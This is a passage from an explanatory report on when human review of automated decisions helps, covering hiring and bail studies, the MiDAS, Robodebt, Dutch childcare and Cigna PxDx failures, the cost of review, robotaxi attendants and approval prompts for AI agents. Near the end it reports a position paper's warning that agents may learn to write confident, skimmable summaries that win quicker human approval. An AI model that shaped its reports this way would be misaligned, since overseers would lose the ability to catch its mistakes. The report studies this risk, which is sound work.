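A reviewer might improve fairness as well as accuracy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied whether recruiters reduce gender bias at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI system listed 100 suitable people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through this list first or go straight to searching the database themselves. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

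The researchers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means that both had the same chance. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.854 for those who looked at it first. Among the people this second group contacted, the ratio was 0.791 for those taken from the AI's list and 0.876 for those the recruiters found afterwards.

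Here the human and the AI together did better than either alone, but there are other possible explanations for the result. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The ratio also compares all women and men in the database, whether or not they suited the job, so a vacancy for a welder could produce a low figure without any bias. Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired, so the study cannot show whether the more balanced shortlists were also better.

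Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, which may have limited their biases. Hiding gender from the software, however, does nothing to correct a reviewer's mistaken beliefs about gender. In an experiment in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021), people estimated how well men and women had done on a maths test, with the help of average scores for similar test-takers. When the averages combined men and women, participants rated women lower, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for each gender, the gap disappeared. A test of the software alone may therefore miss a bias in the final decisions.

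### Time, feedback and practice

The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing, so they had little chance to learn anything the algorithm missed. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters contacted were more balanced by gender than those whose CVs they only glanced at. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer attention, although they did not vary how long recruiters spent.

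Judges also get lopsided feedback. They may hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but they never find out that someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges overreacted to such news. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. This did not detectably reduce misconduct. The better and worse judges had spent similar numbers of years on the bench, so experience alone did not protect against such mistakes.

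Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a later study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct hardly changed. A judge who detains someone on the algorithm's advice is unlikely to be blamed, whatever happens. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a similar effect in the other direction, as recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results suggest that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision, as well as what the judge believes about the defendant.

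Reviewers also need to maintain the skills they are meant to contribute. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to assess calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined after the tool arrived would do as well. There is some reason to doubt it, since the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. But inexperienced staff also have the most to gain from accurate advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60 to 85 percent among non-specialists and did not significantly help experts. A hospital that gives its trainees such a tool may get better decisions now but, in ten years, have fewer people who can tell when the tool is wrong. Most of these experiments are too short to show whether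 that happens.

To find out whether its reviewers help, an agency can fully investigate a random sample of their overrides. If fewer than half were right, review is adding errors, and it could be justified only if the errors it corrects do much more harm than the ones it introduces. To learn how many errors the reviewers miss, the agency also has to investigate some of the decisions they left alone. This is slow when the machine is accurate, since 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 1 percent contain only about ten errors. Mixing old claims with known mistakes into the reviewers' caseload would be quicker, and telling reviewers afterwards which mistakes they missed would give them the feedback that the bail judges never got.

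## Four failures, with and without a human present

An agency that never tests its reviewers may find out how good they are only after something has gone badly wrong. Humans played very different roles in four well-documented failures. Michigan's software accused people of unemployment fraud with little or no human review. Australia removed staff checks on welfare debts. Dutch officials examined families that a risk model had flagged, but did not know why it had flagged them. Doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly signed about 50 refusals a minute. The Dutch and Cigna cases suggest that having a person involved is not enough to protect people.

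### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software compared what claimants told the agency with what employers reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant didn't reply, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded that the claimant repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

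Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in just under two years. The state re-examined 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The state had not yet reviewed the other 31,206 cases, so the error rate for the whole system may have been different. Even if all of those had been correct, 39 percent of the fraud findings would have been false. Bridge Michigan, a news site, later put the number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000.

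The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. Of the fraud findings that people did appeal, only 8 percent were upheld, though people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal.

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a settlement in a federal lawsuit made that change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). By May 2017 it had paid $722,093 in refunds. It owed a refund in only 13 percent of the cases it had reversed, partly because it had often never collected the penalty (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). In 2022 the state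 agreed to pay $20 million to settle another lawsuit.

A caseworker with the employer's records and the power to close a case could have prevented much of this. Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire shows intent. Some of the reversed cases involved no overpayment at all. MiDAS is therefore the clearest case for putting a person back into the decision, provided the agency does not also tell that person to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

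Michigan's unemployment agency may have aimed to limit how many jobless people received benefits. Steve Gray, who helped expose the false findings as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". That share fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019. MiDAS cannot account for the whole fall, because the state had tightened its eligibility laws two years before the software arrived. But if the agency did have that aim, caseworkers might have felt some pressure to confirm the software's findings.

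### Australia's averaged incomes

Before Robodebt, when someone's declared income didn't match their tax records, Australian welfare staff would look into it, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. Robodebt, which began in 2015 as a budget savings measure, replaced these checks. It compared the annual income on a person's tax record with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures didn't match, the Department of Human Services asked the person to explain, sometimes about jobs they had held five years earlier. When someone did not reply, or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

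An invented example shows why this goes wrong. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. The software divides her A$26,000 by 26 and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it calculates that she was overpaid A$450 each time. The department sends her a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

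Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that the method assumes steady earnings all year. This assumption is wrong for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The government collected more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

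That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

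Staff would have cancelled the woman's debt if they had obtained her payslips, but if they had been told to average income whenever payslips were missing, they would have sent her the same bill as the software. Much of the damage came from the department treating its own estimate as a debt unless she could disprove it.

Some people with the power to overrule the department did so, but the scheme continued. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that hears benefit disputes, rejected the use of averaging in numerous decisions. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's overview of the report, records heavy public criticism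 by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts solely by averaging until November 2019.

The people who set the rules had failed even earlier. In January and February 2015, officials at the Department of Social Services warned that the plan might need a change in the law. The proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging in this way, and the commission found the proposal misleading, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. Ministers had full authority to reject the scheme, but they approved it without a proper description of what it would do.

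A 2019 court case established that the method was unlawful. The government settled with the people affected for A$1.2 billion in 2020. In 2025, after the commission's findings came out, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Dutch officials who did not know why

The Dutch Tax Authority also pays an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model, which scored applications on how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. An official checked high-scoring applications by hand, without being told what had produced the score.

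A person had to act before a flagged change took effect. According to Eerste Kamer (2024), a document from the Dutch senate, when a parent already receiving the allowance asked to change it, the authority kept paying the old amount until the official had finished, then paid what the official decided. In principle, this was a stronger safeguard than anything in MiDAS.

An official who receives a file marked as risky, with no reason attached, can't tell whether the cause was a missing receipt or the parent's background. The natural response is to keep looking for a fault. The privacy regulator ruled that the authority had broken the law and discriminated by treating dual nationality as a possible risk, and fined it €2.75 million (DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)). An official who knew that nationality had raised the score could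 have disregarded or reported it.

Some officials may have been part of the problem. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that the regulator investigated after a childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed a tax official keeping records about parents with dual nationality, and a daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their allowance and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. Officials also investigated the customers of whole childminding agencies at once, so the model does not account for every family that was harmed. Telling these officials more about why the model flagged a family would not have corrected their own suspicion of the same kinds of families.

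The repayment rule then made small mistakes ruinous. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and for years the authority reclaimed the entire allowance if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share. Under that reading of the law, a parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might owe all €12,000. Even a careful, fully informed official could bankrupt a family by applying the rule correctly.

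Judges could also have stopped this. They heard evidence from both sides and had the authority to interpret the law differently, but the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld rulings against the parents. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes the head of the privacy regulator calling those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness". The court abandoned its strict reading of the law in 2019, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

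A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the people in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights" (DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). It criticized the government for acting illegally, and politicians and the press for stirring up alarm about fraud. That alarm gave officials a reason to be strict with parents rather than give them the benefit of the doubt.

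The number of families harmed is uncertain. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. The authority stopped using the model in July 2020, and the state offered compensation of €30,000 or more. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). The state seems to have asked for too little proof from parents who said it had wronged them, so the number of people compensated is a poor measure of the number harmed.

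### Cigna's doctors

Cigna's process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a doctor sends a bill, software compares its codes with the list, and Cigna pays automatically if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign a refusal because the test was not medically necessary. The patient has already had the test by then, so the decision is about who pays for it.

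In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours on all 300,000. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." One medical director had refused 121,000 claims.

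Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without human review because paying them was cheaper than reviewing them. A nurse and then a doctor would normally screen a claim before the company refused it, which could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made it cheap to refuse these claims, so the cost of review no longer protected the patients who filed them. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

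Cigna replied that the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94 percent of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that its refusals make up less than 1 percent of all claims. The company added that doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected code, and that patients who used a doctor in its network should not be billed for a refused test. It also says the savings go to employers and other clients. These points suggest that many refusals cost patients nothing, but they do not show how carefully anyone reviewed the refused claims.

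The two sides disagree on that question in a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Even on this account, the doctor is largely repeating the software's comparison of codes. That could catch a software fault, but it would not reveal that a patient needed the test for a reason the codes leave out.

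Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a reason of that kind. He had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor had evidently looked at his records too, so reading the file was not enough to change the result. It changed because the independent reviewer did not work for Cigna, or did not apply its policy so literally.

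Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, and nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. A congressional committee chair noted that about 80 percent of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people, were overturned. ProPublica reports that this figure covers requests for approval before treatment, so it is weak evidence of how often PxDx refusals were wrong.

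Patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx, and dismissed the plaintiffs' demand for the benefits themselves (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courthouse News reports that the court let other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to members and competed unfairly, because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to judge whether care was necessary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

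The accusation that the doctors merely rubber-stamped refusals remains unproven, because the case has not yet gone to trial. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to represent other patients, with the last written arguments on that application due in March 2027.

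### Absent, uninformed and nominal reviewers

The table separates the harm that a reviewer with information, time and authority could have prevented from the harm that would probably have remained.

| Case | The reviewer | Harm a well-equipped reviewer could have prevented | Harm that would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Absent in automatic cases | Fraud findings based only on a mismatch or an unanswered questionnaire | Missed appeals, if the agency still failed to notify people |
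| Robodebt | Removed from the check on income | Debts that payslips would have disproved | Debts from an unlawful method that staff had to apply |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Present but uninformed | Scrutiny of families because of their nationality | Demands for a whole year's allowance over a small gap |
| Cigna | Present but, on the plaintiffs' account, nominal | Refusals that the patient's file contradicted | Refusals under a coverage policy that was too narrow |

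A missing reviewer is, in one respect, the easiest failure to remedy. Michigan could stop the automatic findings, and Australia could stop averaging, because everyone could see that no official had made the decision. The Dutch authority and Cigna could point to a person who had made theirs, which makes a bad process harder to challenge because an outsider first has to find out what the official knew or how long the doctor spent on the decision.

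Uninformed and nominal reviewers also need different remedies. Dutch officials had time to examine a file, and a list of the factors behind each score would have helped the honest ones. A similar list would do little for a Cigna doctor if the doctor spent only a second on it. The doctor would need the patient's record, enough time to read it, and perhaps an employer that did not measure speed. ProPublica found that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

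None of these improvements would reliably have fixed a bad rule. The earlier condition for useful review counts a decision as wrong when it differs from the right answer, but an official usually has to judge it by the agency's rule. If the rule requires a demand for €12,000 over a gap of €300, an official who overturns the demand appears to be making an error. Someone has to change the rule, and in Australia and the Netherlands that took courts, inquiries and years of public pressure.

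In all four cases, the person affected also had to act to undo the decision, often with less access to the evidence than the institution had. Michigan's claimants had to answer a questionnaire they might never have seen, Australians had to find old payslips, Dutch parents had to prove every payment and Cigna's patients had to appeal. Moving that burden to the institution would have helped even without a human reviewer. If Robodebt's software had closed every case in which the department lacked fortnightly income records, it would have missed some real overpayments, but it would not have billed people based on averaged income.

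### Why scandals are a poor sample

These cases show that a person's presence is not enough to protect people, but they cannot show how often human review works. When an official corrects a mistake, no newspaper reports it and no parliament investigates. Outsiders know how well Allegheny County's hotline staff did only because researchers happened to study them. Automated systems that pay people accurately for years without a reviewer get just as little attention.

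Counting failures can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that 1,000 agencies use reviewers and 100 do not, and that three of each kind have a scandal. A list of the six scandals would make the two arrangements look equally dangerous, although the agencies without reviewers failed ten times as often.

These cases also give a skewed picture of who catches failures. Outsiders look like the best protection because journalists, courts, auditors and people close to the families exposed these failures, while those that insiders catch early rarely become famous and those that nobody catches stay unknown. Inquiries also look for people to criticise, and they work with documents that make the warning signs clearer than they were at the time. A better test would take agencies at random, including those with no complaints against them, and re-examine a sample of their decisions with and without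 human review.

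## What human involvement costs

Robodebt and PxDx both saved money on human checks. Checking decisions properly takes time that somebody has to pay for. It also makes claimants wait longer, a burden that doesn't appear in an agency's budget.

### Who bears the cost

| Cost | Example | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A caseworker spends the week checking claims | Taxpayers or customers, or other claimants if the wages come out of the benefit budget |
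| Delay | A correct approval waits for a signature | Decision subjects, especially those who need the money now |
| Added errors | A reviewer overturns a correct award | The family that loses the award |
| Inconsistency | Two reviewers rule differently on the same facts | People whose case goes to the stricter reviewer |
| Lost access | A service never opens in a town because staffing it costs too much | People who would have used it |
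| Strain | A reviewer reads hundreds of nearly identical files | The reviewer, and people whose files come up late in the shift |

Reviewers can differ widely in their decisions. In the bail study, a defendant's freedom depended partly on whether a lenient or a strict judge got the case. Software treats identical files identically, but it also applies the same mistake to everybody, as Robodebt did with averaged incomes. A mixed group of reviewers will probably spare some people from such a mistake.

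Human review can leave some people without a service, which is easy to overlook because they have no decision to complain about. If a lawyer must approve every answer from an automated legal advice line, the line may close at night, and a tenant who faces eviction in the morning gets no answer. Whether the tenant is worse off depends on how good the unchecked answer would have been.

### Hours per error prevented

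The careful reviewer in the earlier example corrected 40 percent of a machine's errors and overturned 1 percent of its correct decisions, which reduced the errors in 10,000 benefit claims from 500 to 395. At 12 minutes a claim, that review takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. That is about 19 hours of review for each of the 105 errors prevented.

If t is the time per claim, and e, d and f are the machine's error rate, the share of errors corrected and the share of correct decisions overturned, then:

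hours per error prevented = t ÷ (e × d − (1 − e) × f)

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Net errors prevented | Hours per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 90 | 310 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 200 | 95 | 105 | 19 |
| 3% | 120 | 97 | 23 | 87 |

As software improves, the same human review becomes worse value long before it becomes harmful. An agency that halves its software's error rate but keeps the same review process may not notice that it now pays several times as much for each error its reviewers prevent.

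If a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, the 19 hours come to about $760. That is worth spending to stop a family from being wrongly denied $5,000 in benefits, but not to prevent a $20 overpayment. Between those extremes, it matters who the error would have hurt. Taxpayers lose $760 if that amount is wrongly paid out, but a family wrongly refused $760 it needed for rent may lose its home.

The average also doesn't show which claims are worth checking. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. Reviewing only the refusals takes 400 hours, corrects 120 errors and adds 17, so preventing each net error takes less than four hours. Reviewing the 8,000 approvals as well takes another 1,600 hours and prevents a net two more errors, or one for every 800 hours of work.

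Hurrying reviewers is a less reliable way to save money. The hasty reviewer from the earlier example might need only three minutes a claim, or 500 hours in all, but would leave 90 more errors than the machine would make alone.

### Twelve minutes of work, eleven weeks of waiting

A 12-minute check can delay a claim by months. If all 10,000 claims arrive at once and three reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on them, the last claimant waits 22 weeks and the average claimant about 11. People whose decisions were already correct gain nothing from the review but wait as long as everyone else.

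Even a small shortage of staff creates a growing backlog. Those three reviewers can check 450 claims a week. If 500 arrive each week, 50 go unchecked, and after a year 2,600 people are waiting. The agency then has to hire another reviewer, turn applicants away or let its reviewers skim, which reduces the delay but makes their checks less accurate.

Telangana's experience with cancelled food cards suggests how slow a real review can be. By July 2022, about three months after the Supreme Court ordered field checks, the state had processed a number of applications equal to about 11 percent of the 1.9 million cancelled cards. Even if officials did all of that work after the order, checking every card at that pace would have taken more than two years. Many families never applied, though, and the figures don't show how many applications were still waiting, so they are a better measure of the review's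 pace than of its backlog.

The delay also did more harm than necessary because the state cancelled the cards before checking. If it had checked first, the cost of the delay would have fallen on the state, which would have kept supplying some households that did not qualify.

### Driverless cars without anyone at the wheel

Driverless taxis are a useful test of these costs because a human attendant must be paid for every hour the car is on the road, and because researchers can count crashes. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

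Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. Waymo takes the human figure from police records in the areas where it operates, raises it to account for unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

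*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found much the same for an earlier period, from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes that met this test than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Injuries were rarer partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

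Both comparisons leave out freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo had already accepted restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until the company satisfies the department that it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that its cars hit nothing. The company has also restricted its freeway driving in other markets.

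Driverless cars can have a low crash rate on city streets and still be a serious hazard on freeways. A car that drives in among road workers without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics, but the next one might kill several people. Most human drivers would recognise a closed road, so these incidents are some of the best evidence for having a person on board.

### The argument over an attendant

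In September 2026 four Minneapolis city councillors proposed that every driverless car carry a "safety monitor", a licensed driver who could reach the steering, brakes and accelerator and would earn at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The council passed a version of the plan, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October its supporters won only seven of the nine votes they needed to override him (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). A Massachusetts bill would also require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle (Revere Journal, *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025). In at least eight states, labour groups blocked bills that would have helped the driverless-car industry (Bloomberg Government, *Driverless Car Legalization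 Push Stalls*, 2026).

Unions argue that driverless cars cope badly with severe weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had failed. Supporters of requiring a human driver also want someone to be accountable for the car, since the rules of the road generally assume a driver whom the police can pull over. Their other main concern is jobs. In *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, Hughes (2026) considers jobs a bigger motive than safety. In *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (MPR News, 2026), Councillor Jamal Osman says that local drivers spend their earnings in the city, whereas money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley".

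Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", and Frey called the measure the council passed a back-door ban. A company that has to pay a driver in every car loses much of the reason for building driverless cars. Waymo also says its service would give people who cannot drive another way to get around. They would miss out on that option if the company stayed away.

The crash figures all compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, so they don't show whether putting an attendant in an automated car, as the proposed rule would require, would reduce crashes. That would take a comparison of automated cars with and without an attendant, which Teoh and colleagues could not make. Of the 89 Waymo crashes they judged serious enough to report, 25 happened with a person supervising, but Waymo publishes its mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for supervised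 cars.

Tesla's early robotaxis in Austin carried safety monitors. They had four reported crashes in about 250,000 miles, or one every 62,500 miles, compared with one every 98,600 for Waymo's cars with no one at the wheel, according to the technology news site TechSpot. Electrek, an electric-car news site, calls the presence of a monitor in every car particularly damning. But four crashes are too few to support much of a conclusion. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 24,000 miles to one every 230,000, a range that includes Waymo's rate. The two companies also use different technology. The monitors may have prevented many other crashes, but Tesla has not said how often they stepped in.

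Attendants can also lose attention, because the better the car drives, the less there is to keep them alert. IIHS warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and can tire people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver in the seat struck and killed a pedestrian.

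By a rough calculation, putting attendants in robotaxis would cost about $4 million for each injury crash prevented. This assumes that a robotaxi averages 15 miles an hour, that an attendant costs $20 an hour, and that attendants would prevent half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars now have. Preventing one crash would then take about 200,000 hours of an attendant's time. Half may be too high, since Teoh and colleagues thought that the Waymo car was not the main cause of 54 of the 64 driverless crashes they judged serious enough to report. Of the 14 injury crashes whose severity was known, 11 were minor.

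On safety grounds alone, this looks like poor value on the streets where Waymo already drives. Minneapolis might reasonably conclude otherwise for its own streets, because Waymo's comparison comes from cities with almost no snow. The calculation also leaves out freeway hazards and blocked roads. It treats the attendant's wage only as a cost, but that wage is income for a driver who would otherwise lose work, and protecting that income is part of the rule's purpose.

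If a rule kept driverless cars out of a city, people would make many of the trips those cars would have handled with human drivers instead. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, each million miles driven by a human instead of a Waymo would lead to roughly three more injury crashes. That may overstate the difference for taxis, because the comparison covers all drivers, including drunk ones, and professional drivers may crash less often. Robotaxis could also add traffic, which would offset some of their safety advantage.

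A person can help a driverless car remotely. Since July 2026 California has required companies that run cars with no human operator on board to keep an emergency phone line and fit the cars with a two-way voice link for emergency responders, according to a California State Assembly summary. In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, Senator Dave Cortese's office says a further bill would set statewide standards for remote operation. One remote worker can help many cars, which spreads the cost, but can't take the wheel when a car is seconds from a line of road workers.

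### AI agents that ask for permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Many agents ask the user to approve a step before taking it. A single task can produce dozens of these requests, whereas an official might review a benefit claim only once.

People are using agents more at work but still keep them under control. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of developers and other professionals, 37 percent used agents at work every day, up from 14 percent in 2025. Yet 63 percent rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) adds that 60 percent blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system. It also cites a 2026 survey of AI engineers, in which 65 percent of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop, and 25 percent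 let them do so with full autonomy. These surveys don't measure how carefully people read what they approve.

If an agent asks for approval 40 times during a task and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, the user spends 20 minutes reading requests. If the user also takes five minutes to notice each one, the agent is idle for more than three hours. An agent left to work overnight may stop at its first request and do nothing until morning. Someone running five such agents gets 200 requests, which take 100 minutes to read properly or ten minutes to approve at three seconds each.

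Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The user is supposed to stop the task when necessary, but also wants it finished. Judging a request properly means keeping track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what might go wrong next. Almost every request is harmless, so approving without reading usually has no bad consequences, and the habit grows. Developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code which passes its tests must be correct.

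Mitchell and colleagues argue that this harms reviewers as well as their reviews, because people who stop doing a task themselves gradually lose the skill to judge it. They also warn that if developers treat quick approval as a sign of good work and train agents on it, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourages even quicker approvals.

Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of it users' accounts of their own experience. It does not measure how quickly approval becomes a habit or how many harmful actions get through as a result. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, which is harder. That is plausible, but users might also learn which few requests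 for approval deserve a careful look.

Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list involve asking people for approval less often. A company can decide in advance which actions need approval, have software check whatever requires no judgement, and let the agent finish a batch of related changes before a person reviews them together. Batching reduces waiting a lot, but the person sees the changes only after the agent has made them. This works well for edits to a copy of a file, which the user can discard, but badly for a payment or an email to a customer. They also suggest testing reviewers with planted errors, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

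### The cost of undoing mistakes

Human review takes staff time, but it also saves some, because when a machine makes a mistake, somebody has to answer the complaints, reopen the files and repay the money. Counting only the reviewers' hours therefore overstates the time that human involvement takes. In the benefit example, suppose the agency spends eight hours undoing each wrong decision. Preventing 105 of them saves 840 hours, which reduces the net time spent on review from 19 hours per prevented error to 11. If undoing a mistake took more than 19 hours, review would save more time than it took.

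The agency saves that time only on mistakes that people challenge. If one wrongly treated family in three complains, the agency saves 280 hours rather than 840, and the review looks almost as expensive as before. The other families still go without their benefit, but their losses do not appear in the agency's accounts. An agency can therefore make its reviewers look like poor value by making it harder to complain, without any change in the number of mistakes.

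Undoing mistakes in bulk can take a lot of money and time. Australia's Robodebt settlements came to about A$1.7 billion. In Telangana, officials reviewed about 13 applications for every card they restored, and each application also took a family's time.

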